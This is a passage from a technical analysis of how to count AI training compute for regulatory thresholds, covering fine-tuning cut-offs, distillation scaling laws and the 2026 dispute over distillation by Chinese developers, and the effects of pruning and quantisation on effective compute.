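Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold of 1e26 FLOP. Pistillo and Villalobos wanted to stop developers from training a model to just below the threshold and calling the rest of the training fine-tuning. They proposed that the United States count fine-tuning once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether in one run or several.

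One group of researchers looked for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably improves a model. They estimated the random variation in loss at about 1% and took a 2% fall as the smallest significant improvement. They calculated that this fall would take 14.4% more compute, then rounded that figure up. The 14.4% is far too low because their calculation ignores the irreducible loss.

Chinchilla is a natural test case, because the scaling law they cite comes from the same paper. The following calculation is new and keeps the model at 70 billion parameters. Under the published constants, the loss after 1.4 trillion tokens is

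1.69 + 0.0835 + 0.1632 = 1.937

Training on 14.4% more data multiplies the last term by 1.144^(−0.28) ≈ 0.963, which lowers the loss by 0.006, or 0.3%. To lower it by 2%, the last term has to fall from 0.1632 to 0.1244, which takes (0.1632 / 0.1244)^(1/0.28) ≈ 2.6 times as much data. The refitted constants make the gap wider:

| Chinchilla, size fixed | Published constants | Refitted constants |
|---|---|---|
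| Fall in loss from 14.4% more data | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| Data needed for a 2% lower loss | 2.6 times | 7.7 times |

By the proposal's own standard of a 2% improvement, the cut-off for a model of this kind should therefore be at least 160% of the original compute, instead of 15%. But this only applies to more training on general text, and targeted fine-tuning can change a model greatly with far less compute. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used 3.75% of the original compute, and the training that raised the GSM8K score from 45% to 68% used 2%, so neither would have counted. Pistillo and Villalobos mention a similar exception, in which one change in the training objective greatly improved performance on practical tasks using 0.1% to 1% of the pre-training compute.

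So 15% is too low to indicate a general improvement, but still high enough to miss many specific ones. For the hypothetical base model, it amounts to 1.08e23 FLOP, or full fine-tuning on 2.25 trillion tokens, which is far more than most people who fine-tune models use.

Pistillo and Villalobos also give practical reasons for the 15% cut-off that don't depend on the calculation. At the time, fewer than ten developers seemed to have trained models above 1.5e25 FLOP, so a regulator could keep track of them. For a model at the 1e26 FLOP threshold, 15% of the training compute would cost around $15 million, so the cut-off spares individuals and small organisations. These are fair arguments for having some cut-off, but they would support 10% or 30% equally well.

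A cut-off also lets developers exceed a compute threshold without officially crossing it. A developer could train a model with 9e25 FLOP and fine-tune it with another 14%, for a true total of 1.03e26, while officially staying below 1e26. One example in the proposal seems to be a mistake. It says that models trained with 1.5e25 FLOP would fall within the American threshold, but such a model would need another 8.5e25 FLOP to reach 1e26, more than five times its original training compute.

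### Fine-tuning can lower abilities too

Fine-tuning changes weights that the model also uses for other tasks, so it can damage abilities that the new training data doesn't exercise. The reference passes in reinforcement learning limit this damage but don't rule it out.

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese, and the model did poorly at writing and open-ended questions. DeepSeek added a reward for staying in one language, which slightly reduced performance, but accepted this because people preferred the more readable answers. In the chess experiments, more reinforcement learning sometimes lowered pass@16 a little even as pass@1 rose.

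Further training leaves some abilities unchanged. The 16-attempt version of *RLP* raised the average mathematics score from 36% to 48% but left GPQA at 27.5%. Epoch AI found essentially no benefit from reasoning training on about a tenth of the benchmarks it checked, and an improvement of over 5 percentage points on most of the rest. Tests of creative writing and of guessing where a photograph was taken showed little benefit, perhaps because these skills are harder to train than mathematics. Benchmarks favour tasks with clear answers, so the share of real work that benefits may be smaller than the share of benchmarks.

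A loss of ability gives a compute-equivalent gain below 1. If fine-tuning on mathematics raised the base model's loss on ordinary text by 0.02, the gain along the best split would be (0.2585 / 0.2785)^6.5 ≈ 0.62 under the published constants. By this measure, the model would have lost 38% of its effective compute, but a mathematics test might show a tenfold gain, and averaging the two would hide both changes.

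### Does fine-tuning create abilities or bring them out?

If fine-tuning only brings out what a base model can already do, someone could get the same results from the base model by sampling more answers. This is why researchers compare success over many attempts. A model that solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt has

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

At p = 1%, the model almost always fails on a single attempt, but it has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts and a 92% chance in 256. If reinforcement learning raises p to 50%, pass@1 rises by 49 percentage points but pass@256 rises by only about 8.

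*Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* discusses a 2025 study in which Yue and colleagues found that, given enough attempts, base language models matched or beat the versions tuned by reinforcement learning. Yue and colleagues concluded that the tuning mainly sharpens reasoning patterns the base model already prefers. Pistillo and Villalobos cite earlier work on the internal workings of fine-tuned models, which also found that fine-tuning mostly strengthened existing mechanisms, but that work predates large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning.

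Other experiments suggest that fine-tuning can add new abilities. Yuan and colleagues (2025) reported that reinforcement learning can combine skills from pre-training into new ones. Sun and colleagues (2025) saw sudden breakthroughs on some problems and outright failure on others. According to Khatri and colleagues, the ProRL study found that a 1.5-billion-parameter model developed new solution strategies after about 16,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning, an unusually long run.

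The chess experiments show the effects of training in more detail, because the researchers could calculate the probability of every legal move before and after it. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already among the model's top three. On hard puzzles, it more often lifted a correct move from below 5% into the top three, but it also more often reinforced a wrong move that the model already ranked first. Raising every move's probability to the same power explained the changes only moderately well, so the training did more than sharpen the model uniformly.

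However, a probability just below 5% is a loose threshold for calling a move "nearly absent". A move with a probability of 4% has a 48% chance of appearing at least once in 16 attempts, so making it more likely could still count as bringing out an existing ability. The case for a new ability is stronger when a solution needs several such moves. Three in a row at 4% each have a combined probability of about 1 in 16,000, so a few dozen samples would almost certainly miss that sequence.

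The dispute is therefore partly about how many attempts a base model can need and still count as "already able" to solve a problem. Both sides could accept that reinforcement learning makes rare successes common, and that some of those successes were too rare to find with a reasonable amount of sampling. It is harder to settle whether reinforcement learning can produce solutions that had no measurable probability in the base model, because no finite number of failures shows that the probability was zero.

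The number of attempts used to measure effective compute has to match the intended use. A programmer with automatic tests can generate a hundred solutions and keep one that works, so pass@100 is a reasonable measure. By that measure, reinforcement learning may be worth little extra pre-training. Someone asking for medical advice can't test the answers this way and will probably read only the first one, so pass@1 is a better fit.

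## How much training compute is a distilled model worth?

A student model usually performs better than its own training compute would suggest, because it benefits from the teacher's training. In experiments on general text and on following instructions, the benefit has mostly been equivalent to 1.4 to 4 times the student's own training compute. These figures exclude the teacher's compute. When it is included, the saving often disappears.

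### What the student receives

At each position, ordinary text gives a model one correct next token. After "she poured herself a cup of", the text might continue with "tea". A teacher model can instead supply a probability for every possible token, perhaps 45% for "tea", 35% for "coffee" and 5% for "water". A model would have to read many similar sentences to learn those proportions from text, so it can learn more per token from the teacher's full output probabilities.

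This advantage shrinks as training gets longer. Ordinary text is a noisier guide to the true proportions than the teacher's probabilities, but its noise averages out over many sentences, while the teacher's mistakes remain however long the student trains. Noise reduction is one of several proposed explanations for why distillation works, and Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues note in *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) that researchers have not agreed on one.

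A developer who sees only the teacher's written answers gets one token per position, as with ordinary text. These answers can still be valuable because the developer chooses the questions and can discard wrong answers. Reasoning traces, in which the teacher writes out its steps, also show the student how to reach an answer.

In a third approach, on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and the teacher rates each token, so the student gets feedback on its own mistakes. Gu, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *MiniLLM*, compared this with the other approaches. They fine-tuned students on about 12,500 instructions and had GPT-4 rate the answers relative to reference answers:

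| What the student learned from | OPT 1.3B | OPT 2.7B | OPT 6.7B | LLaMA 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written answers | 52.6 | 55.4 | 67.9 | 73.0 |
| Teacher's written answers | 51.0 | 57.6 | 69.6 | 73.6 |
| Teacher's probabilities | 52.7 | 60.5 | 68.6 | 73.7 |
| Teacher's ratings of the student's own answers | 60.7 | 63.2 | 70.8 | 76.4 |

The 13-billion-parameter teachers scored 70.3 (OPT) and 79.0 (LLaMA). Training on the teacher's full probabilities was not consistently better here than training on its written answers, but having the teacher rate the student's own answers helped every model.

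### A scaling law for distillation

Busbridge and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss of a student that learns from a teacher's full probabilities:

Ls = Lt + Lt^−2.549 × R × (2243 / Ns^0.321 + 24181 / Ds^0.637)^0.764

R = (1 + (Lt / (1.315 × L0))^11.1)^−47.0

Ls is the student's loss and Lt the teacher's. Ns is the student's parameter count, without the tables that convert tokens to numbers, and Ds is the number of tokens it trains on. L0 is the loss the student would have reached through ordinary training on the same number of tokens, which comes from a separate fit:

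L0 = 1.220 + (3355 / N^0.408 + 18186 / D^0.431)^0.452

The student's loss is therefore the teacher's loss plus an imitation gap. The gap narrows as the student gets larger or trains for longer. It widens as the teacher improves, because a better teacher is harder to imitate. R is close to 1 when the teacher is much better than the student, and falls towards 0 as the student's performance approaches the teacher's.

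The fit uses 697 training runs on English web text. Models had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters and trained on up to 512 billion tokens. One set of runs varied the students' size and data with fixed teachers, another varied the teachers with fixed students, and a third paired many teachers with students of five sizes. The students trained only on the teacher's probabilities, not on the actual next token. The formula matches the results to within about 1%.

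However, the law never predicts a lower loss for the student than for the teacher, because the imitation gap cannot be negative. Some students in the experiments did beat their teachers, so the law cannot describe those cases accurately.

It does reproduce the capacity gap, the finding that a stronger teacher can produce a worse student. The table applies the published constants to a student with 198 million parameters. The teachers' losses are roughly those of models trained on 20 tokens per parameter. "Equivalent" is the amount of ordinary training that would give the same student the same loss.

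| Teacher | Student's loss, 4 billion tokens | Equivalent | Student's loss, 128 billion tokens | Equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.79 | 4 billion | 2.48 | 128 billion |
| 550 million parameters, loss 2.50 | 2.67 | 10 billion | 2.53 | 52 billion |
| 2.4 billion parameters, loss 2.20 | 2.58 | 25 billion | 2.45 | 305 billion |
| 12.6 billion parameters, loss 1.94 | 2.54 | 47 billion | 2.48 | 154 billion |

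In the short run, the strongest teacher is best, and distilling from it is worth about 12 times as much ordinary training. In the long run, the middle teacher is best, and distilling from the strongest is worth only 1.2 times as much. The weakest teacher makes the student worse than having no teacher. These equivalents are rough, since a 1% error in the loss would put the estimate of 305 billion tokens anywhere from about 150 billion to 800 billion.

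Busbridge and colleagues attribute the capacity gap to a difference in learning ability between teacher and student, which includes differences in size. The mismatch between the student's probabilities and the teacher's grew as teachers improved, and was largest where the teacher was most confident.

With enough data or compute, ordinary training always matches distillation. According to Busbridge and colleagues, distillation is more efficient only if the student's training data or compute stays below a limit that rises with the student's size, and the teacher already exists or will have other uses.

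### How the teacher's cost changes the saving

The second condition depends on which of the teacher's operations count. Busbridge and colleagues add the teacher's own training to the cost formula for distillation, along with two switches. In simplified form, it becomes

C = 6 × Ns × Ds + 2 × Nt × (a × Ds + 3 × b × Dt)

where Nt and Dt are the teacher's parameters and training tokens. Setting a to 1 counts the teacher's forward passes for the student, and setting b to 1 counts the teacher's own training. Values in between are possible.

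Suppose a student with 1.82 billion parameters trains on 36 billion tokens, and its teacher has 7.75 billion parameters and trained on 155 billion tokens. The law predicts a loss of 2.18 for the student. Ordinary training of a model the same size would need about 81 billion tokens, or 8.8e20 FLOP, to reach that loss. The student's effective compute is therefore 8.8e20 FLOP if the reference recipe keeps model size fixed.

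| What counts | Total FLOP | Relative to ordinary training with the same result |
|---|---|---|
| Student's training only | 4.0e20 | 0.45 |
| Plus the teacher's forward passes | 9.6e20 | 1.1 |
| Plus the teacher's training, but not its forward passes | 7.6e21 | 8.6 |
| Everything | 8.2e21 | 9.2 |

The student is the same in every row. Counting only its own training compute understates its effective compute by a factor of 2.2, and counting the teacher's compute as well overstates it by a factor of 9. Ordinary training is therefore the better choice for a developer who needs a single student and has no teacher. If the developer stored the teacher's outputs and reused them, distilling about 16 such students would save as much compute as the teacher required.

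The teacher's training compute is also a poor guide to how much the teacher helps the student. In this law, the teacher's size and training data affect the student only through the teacher's loss. A teacher with 3 billion parameters and 920 billion training tokens would have the same loss as the one in the example, so it would produce an equally good student, but training it would take 2.3 times as much compute.

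Other experiments cast doubt on whether a teacher's loss is enough to predict how much the student improves. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) found that it predicted improvement on text like the training data, but not on other kinds of text. Among teachers with the same loss, smaller ones trained on more tokens often helped more. Lu and Liu also got better results by mixing the teacher's probabilities with the actual next tokens, whereas Busbridge and colleagues found that mixing made little difference. As *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out, the scaling law covers only distillation on existing text, so it may not apply to students that learn from their own answers.

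### Savings measured in experiments

Lu and Liu trained a student with 1.7 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens with each of 24 teachers. For a reference curve, they also trained models of the same size without a teacher on up to 300 billion tokens. The best result on text like the training data was a 4.3% lower perplexity (a measure derived from loss). On the reference curve, a model without a teacher needs about 71 billion tokens to match that, 1.4 times as many as the student used. The ratio was about 1.7 for the best result on other text and about 1.6 for the best result on benchmarks.

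These gains exclude the teacher's compute. One of the teachers that produced the 4.3% improvement has 8 billion parameters, so its forward passes took 8e20 FLOP, more than the 5.1e20 FLOP used to train the student. Training the student without a teacher on 71 billion tokens would have taken 7.2e20 FLOP.

Pistillo and Villalobos use the results of Gu and colleagues to show that the best distilled models match ordinary ones with 60% less compute, a 2.5-fold gain. We can check this figure using the scores of the OPT models. The distilled 1.3-billion-parameter model scored 60.7, between the scores of the 2.7- and 6.7-billion-parameter models that learned from human-written answers. Interpolating on a logarithmic scale suggests that it matches an ordinary model with about 4 billion parameters. If all the OPT models trained on the same number of tokens, the saving is 67%. With other tests and another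 metric, the saving ranges from 37% to 74%, so 60% is a fair summary. But the 60% excludes the compute used to train the 13-billion-parameter teacher, which was ten times the compute used to train the student.

The savings can be larger for reasoning. DeepSeek used its R1 model to write training examples for smaller models from other developers. The students based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 trained on about 800,000 examples, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026). *DeepSeek-R1* compares the 32-billion-parameter student with a model of the same size trained with over 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning instead. The student scored 72.6% on the AIME mathematics competition, and the other model scored 47.0%. On GPQA Diamond's science questions, they scored 62.1% and 55.0% respectively.

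Distillation probably took much less direct compute than reinforcement learning. At an assumed 5,000 tokens per example, one pass through the data takes about 7.7e20 FLOP, and generating the examples with R1 took about 3e20, plus whatever went into discarded ones. If the reinforcement learning used 512 answers per step, as for R1-Zero, and 8,000 tokens per answer, it took about 1.3e22. But the pre-training behind R1 took about 3.3e24 FLOP, over 4,000 times as much as the student's fine-tuning. The comparison therefore shows how useful an existing strong teacher is, but is little evidence of which method would need the least compute to produce a good small model from scratch.

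A distilled model can also gain abilities that its base model rarely or never shows. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue et al., 2025) found that base models caught up with their tuned versions over many attempts. But a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, which the study also tested, stayed clearly ahead of its base model at every number of attempts. So its advantage was not just that it got the same answers more reliably.

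Bao, Li and colleagues published a more controlled comparison, *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation*, in September 2026. They applied reinforcement learning on school and competition mathematics to five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, then used each trained model to teach starting models of all five sizes. When teacher and student were the same size, the student's best accuracy was within 0.5 percentage points of what reinforcement learning had achieved directly. Students larger than their teachers always outperformed them.

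The smallest student showed a capacity gap again. It reached 40.8% with the 3-billion-parameter teacher, 39.0% with the 7-billion one and 37.7% with the 14-billion one. Across all pairs, the student's best error rate roughly followed

error = 0.97 × Ns^−0.30 × Nt^0.27 × (teacher's error)^0.95

with sizes in billions of parameters, and Nt capped at the student's size. Between two teachers with the same score, the one half the size leaves the student with about 17% fewer errors. Each pair had only one training run, and the researchers picked the best point of each run on the test questions themselves, which flatters the students slightly.

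Using a small teacher to train a large student saves little compute per token compared with reinforcement learning with a rule-based reward. In both cases, the 14-billion-parameter student has to generate answers and train on them, which takes 8 operations per parameter per token. Any substantial saving therefore has to come from needing fewer answers.

### The proposal to assume a tenfold saving

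Pistillo and Villalobos want regulators to account for such savings. They propose that a student should face the same rules as its teacher whenever the teacher exceeds a compute threshold. They also suggest dividing the threshold for students by the factor by which distillation reduces compute, which they estimate at up to ten. A tenfold reduction would lower the EU's threshold for distilled models from 1e25 to 1e24 FLOP, and the threshold in the since-revoked US executive order from 1e26 to 1e25 FLOP.

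Their examples measure different things. Two come from reinforcement learning: kickstarting, in which a new agent learns partly from trained ones, and reincarnation, which reuses earlier agents to train a new one faster.

| Example | What it compares | Reported saving |
|---|---|---|
| TinyBERT | Model size | 7.5 times smaller than its teacher |
| DistilBERT | Model size | 40% smaller than its teacher |
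| Orca | Training compute | 10 times less than ChatGPT |
| MiniMA | Training compute | 50 times less |
| MiniLLM | Training compute | 60% less |
| Kickstarting | Training steps | 9.6 times fewer |
| Reincarnation | Training compute | 10 to 15 times less to match the earlier agent, 2 to 5 times less to surpass it |

The proposal assumes that students can be ten times smaller than their teachers and concludes that they need ten times less training compute. That holds if student and teacher train on the same number of tokens. If the student trains on ten times fewer tokens, it needs a hundred times less compute, and if it trains on ten times more, it needs as much as the teacher.

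The compute examples are also hard to interpret. Orca's compute is compared with ChatGPT's, which OpenAI has not published. MiniMA's fiftyfold saving may leave out compute inherited from its teacher. *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models* (2023), which introduced MiniMA, made each student in its pilot experiments by pruning the teacher. If MiniMA was made the same way, it contains some of its teacher's weights, and a full count would include the compute used to train them.

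The scaling law predicts a tenfold saving in training compute for a very small student trained briefly with a strong teacher, and reasoning tasks may bring similar gains. For students that train on general text for as long as commercial models do, a factor of about 2 fits the evidence better. The saving depends on the teacher, the length of training and the test, so no single divisor will treat equally capable models equally.

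The rule based on the teacher's compute avoids this problem. It would cover the earlier example of an 8-billion-parameter student with a 400-billion-parameter teacher, which falls below even the lowered EU threshold by a factor of 20. But like any count that includes the teacher's training, it would also cover trivial students, and it only works if the regulator knows which model was the teacher. Pistillo and Villalobos argue that enforcement would be manageable, because fewer than 40 organisations had trained models above 1e24 FLOP by the end of 2024. They concede that the number could grow quickly, because distillation takes few resources, as shown by the team of six that developed Orca.

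### Does the student match its teacher on unfamiliar tasks?

The benefits of distillation can extend well beyond the training data, but in general the student doesn't catch up with a much larger teacher. Lu and Liu tested their students on 11 other collections of text, including legal and medical documents, code and other languages, and on 15 benchmarks. These are approximate results for the 1.7-billion-parameter student with an 8-billion-parameter teacher trained on 80 billion tokens:

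| Test | Without a teacher | With the teacher | Teacher itself | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on text like the training data (lower is better) | 12.2 | 11.7 | 8.4 | 14% |
| Perplexity on 11 other collections | 15.7 | 14.5 | 11.0 | 25% |
| Accuracy on 15 benchmarks | 40.1% | 41.7% | 44.9% | 33% |

The student improved more on unfamiliar text than on text like its training data, so an effective-compute figure based only on loss on the training distribution would understate the benefit of distillation for this model. The researchers chose the best mix of teacher probabilities and real tokens separately for each type of test, so the reported gains are slightly overstated.

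Distillation on instructions shows a similar pattern. Compared with fine-tuning on human-written answers, on-policy distillation closed 46% of the gap between the 1.3-billion-parameter OPT student and its teacher on instructions from the same collection as the training data. It closed 51% and 58% on two other collections. However, all three collections involve short written answers to everyday requests, so they don't differ much.

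It is less clear how far reasoning ability carries over. Bao and colleagues trained and tested their students on the same two mathematics datasets. The scores for R1's students come from mathematics, science and coding, where R1 had extensive training. High scores in these subjects do not show that a student would match its teacher at other tasks, such as planning a long project or answering obscure factual questions.

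### The dispute over Chinese models

A 2026 dispute between American and Chinese developers showed how hard it can be to establish inherited compute. Most of the public information comes from Reuters, whose November 2026 report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, describes the main accusations. In September, Anthropic said it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its Claude models to suspected distillation campaigns by Chinese developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. OpenAI made similar accusations against individuals associated with Moonshot.

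Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model. It told China's *National Business Daily* in July that the gains came from original changes to the underlying architecture. An unnamed person familiar with Moonshot and Z.ai told Reuters that safeguards against distillation had since slowed Moonshot's development, and that the company had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models instead. Another said that such safeguards were part of the reason for delays to Z.ai's next flagship model. Neither company had responded to Reuters by publication.

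Even if Anthropic's count is exactly right, it allows only a rough estimate of compute, because Anthropic has not published the size of its models and the length of the exchanges is unknown. If each exchange produced between 500 and 10,000 tokens, and the models activate between 50 billion and 1 trillion parameters per token, generating the answers took between 1e22 and 4e24 FLOP, a 400-fold range. That total covers several developers, and under the European Commission's rule for private synthetic data, each would have to count its share. Any count that includes teacher models would also add the training compute of the Claude models, which is unpublished too.

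Reuters found much clearer evidence that distillation is common than of how much it contributes. For *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times, also in November 2026, it reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and government documents. In one case, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and assembled 10,750 examples to train a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters. Assuming 5,000 tokens per example, one pass through this data takes about 2.3e19 FLOP, which adds a negligible amount to the Qwen model's training compute. The compute behind o1 is unknown.

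Distillation itself is not illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic both restrict the use of their outputs to train competing models. US officials have accused Chinese companies of industrial-scale distillation and say some of it may be intellectual property theft. According to a US official, Chinese officials replied at a meeting in July that distillation is a standard technique, but said they were open to acting against actual theft. RAND's *Countering Model Distillation* (2026) argues that technical countermeasures alone are unlikely to remove the incentives to distil, even if they raise the cost or make the resulting models worse, and that governments may need broader policies.

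The two sides also disagree about how much of Chinese models' progress distillation explains. A US official told Reuters that Washington sees it as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap with American ones. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations called it one factor among several, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design. To settle the question for a particular model, its developer would have to retrain it without the American models' outputs and compare the two versions.

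## What is a model's compute after pruning or quantisation?

Pruning and quantisation don't reduce the compute already used to train a model, even if they make the model worse. If someone rounded the base model's weights so coarsely that it wrote gibberish, its training compute would still be 7.2e23 FLOP.

### Three conventions

Take the earlier case of a developer who cuts the base model from 8 billion to 4 billion parameters. There are three ways to give the smaller model a number:

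| Convention | Calculation | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the parent's total | 6 × 8e9 × 1.5e13, plus any retraining | 7.2e23 |
| Recompute at the new size | 6 × 4e9 × 1.5e13 | 3.6e23 |
| Estimate effective compute | Training compute that would give the same measured performance | 1.2e23, if the model performs like a 4-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on the same data |

Erben and colleagues count all computation behind the parameter updates. Under this rule, a pruned or quantised model keeps its parent's total, because the surviving weights got their values from the full training run. This total is easy to check, and a developer cannot lower it by compressing the model, but it does not reflect any damage from compression.

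An outsider who reads that a pruned model has 4 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens might recompute its training FLOP at the new size. The result describes a training run that never happened, and it can rank models wrongly. *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (Muralidharan, Sreenivas et al., 2024) compares several pruned versions of Nvidia's Nemotron-4 15B, each retrained on 1.8 billion tokens. Removing whole layers left 9.39 billion parameters and a loss of 2.155, while making the layers narrower left 7.74 billion parameters and a lower loss of 2.049. Recomputing at the new size would assign 21% more compute to the worse model. It also fails for quantisation, which doesn't change the number of parameters, so a ruined 2-bit version of the base model would still get 7.2e23 FLOP.

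Effective compute depends on how well the pruned model performs. If it matches a 4-billion-parameter model trained from scratch on 15 trillion tokens, the published constants of Hoffmann and colleagues predict a loss of 1.995. A developer using the best split between model size and data could reach that loss with 1.2e23 FLOP. The base model's effective compute by the same method is 3.6e23 FLOP, so pruning has removed about two thirds of it. (This figure matches the recomputed one by coincidence.) If the reference recipe always uses 15 trillion tokens and varies only the model size, the pruned model's effective compute is 3.6e23 FLOP. Recomputing is therefore correct under that recipe, but only if the pruned model is as good as one trained from scratch at its size.

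### Effective parameter count

The effective parameter count is the size of the uncompressed model that would perform as well as the compressed one after training on the same data. Researchers write it as the original count N times a multiplier, eff, which is 1 for an uncompressed model and close to 0 for a useless one. The scaling law becomes

L = a / (N × eff)^b + c / D^d + e

If the reference recipe keeps the amount of data fixed, effective compute is 6 × N × eff × D. Otherwise, the law gives a loss, which the best-split formula converts into effective compute in FLOP.

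The idea started with sparse models, in which some of the weights are zero. Frantar, Riquelme and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Sparsely-Connected Foundation Models*, trained 48 small language models with between 0% and 87.5% of their weights set to zero and fitted

L = (16.8 × (1 − S)^0.722 + 45.0) / N^0.245 + (6.9e8 / D)^0.203 + 0.651

where S is the share of zeros and N counts only the non-zero weights. Sparsity changes the size term and leaves the data term alone. At 50% sparsity, a model matches a dense one (with no zeros) that has 1.59 times as many weights as its own non-zero ones. The factor is 2.16 at 75% sparsity and 2.63 at 87.5%. A sparse model does better than its non-zero weights alone would suggest because the choice of which weights to keep also carries information.

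If the base model were half zeros and followed this law, its 4 billion remaining weights would be equivalent to about 6.4 billion weights in a dense model. The gain depends on where the zeros are. Putting two zeros in every group of four weights, a pattern that lets some chips skip the zeros, gave a factor of 1.56, almost as good as allowing the zeros to be anywhere. With three zeros in every four weights, the factor was only 1.62, compared with 2.16 when the zeros could be anywhere.

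These sparse models took more compute to train than their final size suggests, because Frantar and colleagues began each run with a dense model and removed weights gradually during the middle half of training. By their formula for training compute, a run that ends with 4 billion non-zero weights after 15 trillion tokens takes about 5.0e23 FLOP if the hardware skips every zero, and 7.2e23 if it skips none. Applying 6ND to the non-zero weights gives only 3.6e23 FLOP.

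*Compression Scaling Laws* (Frantar, Evci and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to quantisation and measured sparsity again with better-tuned training. The table applies the paper's multipliers to the base model, using the published constants of Hoffmann and colleagues for the last column.

| Compression | Multiplier | Effective parameters | Effective compute, same data | Effective compute, best split |
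|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 8.0 billion | 7.2e23 | 3.6e23 |
| 4-bit weights | 0.923 | 7.4 billion | 6.6e23 | 3.2e23 |
| 50% of weights zero | 0.871 | 7.0 billion | 6.3e23 | 2.9e23 |
| 2-bit weights | 0.702 | 5.6 billion | 5.1e23 | 2.1e23 |
| 75% of weights zero | 0.622 | 5.0 billion | 4.5e23 | 1.7e23 |
| 1-bit weights | 0.466 | 3.7 billion | 3.4e23 | 1.1e23 |

Results are worse if the developer also rounds the activations, the values that pass from layer to layer. The multiplier is then 0.857 at 8 bits, 0.747 at 4, 0.289 at 2 and 0.067 at 1. An 8-billion-parameter model with 1-bit weights and activations would perform like an ordinary one with about 540 million parameters.

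The law assumes that a multiplier stays the same however long training lasts. Frantar and colleagues checked this at twice the usual amount of data and found almost no change. The base model was trained on about 94 times the usual amount, so the table extrapolates far beyond what they tested.

### Predicting the multiplier

The multipliers in the table come from separate fits for each format. Panferov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations*, found a way to predict them. They compress random numbers from a bell curve instead of a model's weights and measure the average squared error, as a share of the numbers' variance. The multiplier is then

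eff = c1 × tanh(c2 × b)^c3, with b = log(error) / log(1/4)

With an ideal encoding, each extra bit cuts the squared error to a quarter, so b acts as a count of useful bits. For example, setting the smaller half of the numbers to zero leaves a squared error of about 7%, the same as an ideal encoding with 1.9 bits. The tanh function rises steeply at first and then levels off, so each additional bit matters less. The three constants still need fitting for each type of compression, but not for each bit width.

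This law fits almost as well as one with a separate multiplier for every format. Panferov and colleagues also found that the multipliers of combined formats can be multiplied together, except in extreme cases. With the multipliers in the table, a model with 4-bit weights, half of them zero, would have 0.923 × 0.871 ≈ 0.80 of its original effective parameters. The experiments used models with only 30 to 200 million parameters.

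Later work has kept the same basic form. *1-Bit Wonder* (2026) again models precision as a multiplier on the parameter count that levels off as bits increase. In the sparsity law of *When Data Is Scarce* (2026), sparsity changes the constants but not the exponents on compute. If that holds, a given level of sparsity multiplies effective training compute by the same factor at every scale, which is true of few other modifications.

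All these laws describe models that developers compressed during training, so that the weights could adapt. People who download a finished model usually compress it after training, and the multipliers may be far too high for these models.

### Quantising a finished model

Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, trained 465 models, most of them very small, and then rounded their weights to various bit widths. The loss this added followed

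added loss = k × D^0.51 / N^0.34 × e^(−P / 0.59)

where P is the number of bits per weight and k is a constant. Doubling the training data raises the added loss by about 42%, and doubling the model's size lowers it by about 21%. Each bit removed multiplies it by 5.4. Kumar and colleagues suggest that a model trained for longer packs more information into each weight, so that rounding does more harm.

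There could therefore be a point after which more training makes the quantised model worse. Past that point, extra data still lowers the original model's loss, but it raises the loss added by rounding by a larger amount. At 8 bits, reaching this point would take too much data for it to matter in practice.

*Low-Bit Quantization Favors Undertrained LLMs* (2024) reports the same pattern in more than 1,500 quantised snapshots of the Pythia models, which have 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The snapshots come from various points in training, up to 206 billion tokens. The fitted formula is

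added loss = 0.017 × D^0.5251 / (N^0.2261 × P^5.4967)

The study concludes that a model that loses almost nothing at low precision has probably been trained too little to use the full precision. The table applies the formula to two versions of an 8-billion-parameter model. The short training run falls within the range of the Pythia data, and the long run produced the base model. The last column converts the losses into effective compute, using Hoffmann and colleagues' published constants and the best split of compute between parameters and training data.

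| Training tokens | Bits | Loss before | Added loss | Loss after | Effective compute remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 billion | 4 | 2.15 | 0.04 | 2.19 | 57% |
| 200 billion | 3 | 2.15 | 0.20 | 2.35 | 9% |
| 15 trillion | 4 | 1.95 | 0.40 | 2.35 | 0.2% |
| 15 trillion | 3 | 1.95 | 1.94 | 3.89 | 0.0001% |

According to these numbers, the 4-bit base model would perform like a model with 1.7 billion parameters trained on about 80 billion tokens. It would be worse than the 4-bit model from the short run, despite 75 times more training. Training an 8-billion-parameter model beyond about 1 trillion tokens would make its 4-bit version worse.

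This is hard to believe. *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026), which covers several model families, methods and sizes, finds that 4-bit quantisation of the weights usually preserves performance. Damage becomes apparent at 3 bits, where it varies greatly with the task, method and model size, and is often broad at 2 bits. The base model's training is also 73 times longer than the longest in the Pythia data, and the calculation combines two laws fitted to different text. The constants of Kumar and colleagues are no more helpful. For the base model at 4 bits, they give an added loss of either 0.04 or 0.40, depending on the sign of an offset that the appendix leaves unclear, and Kumar and colleagues warn that the constants are unlikely to be useful elsewhere.

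### Is the amount of data really to blame?

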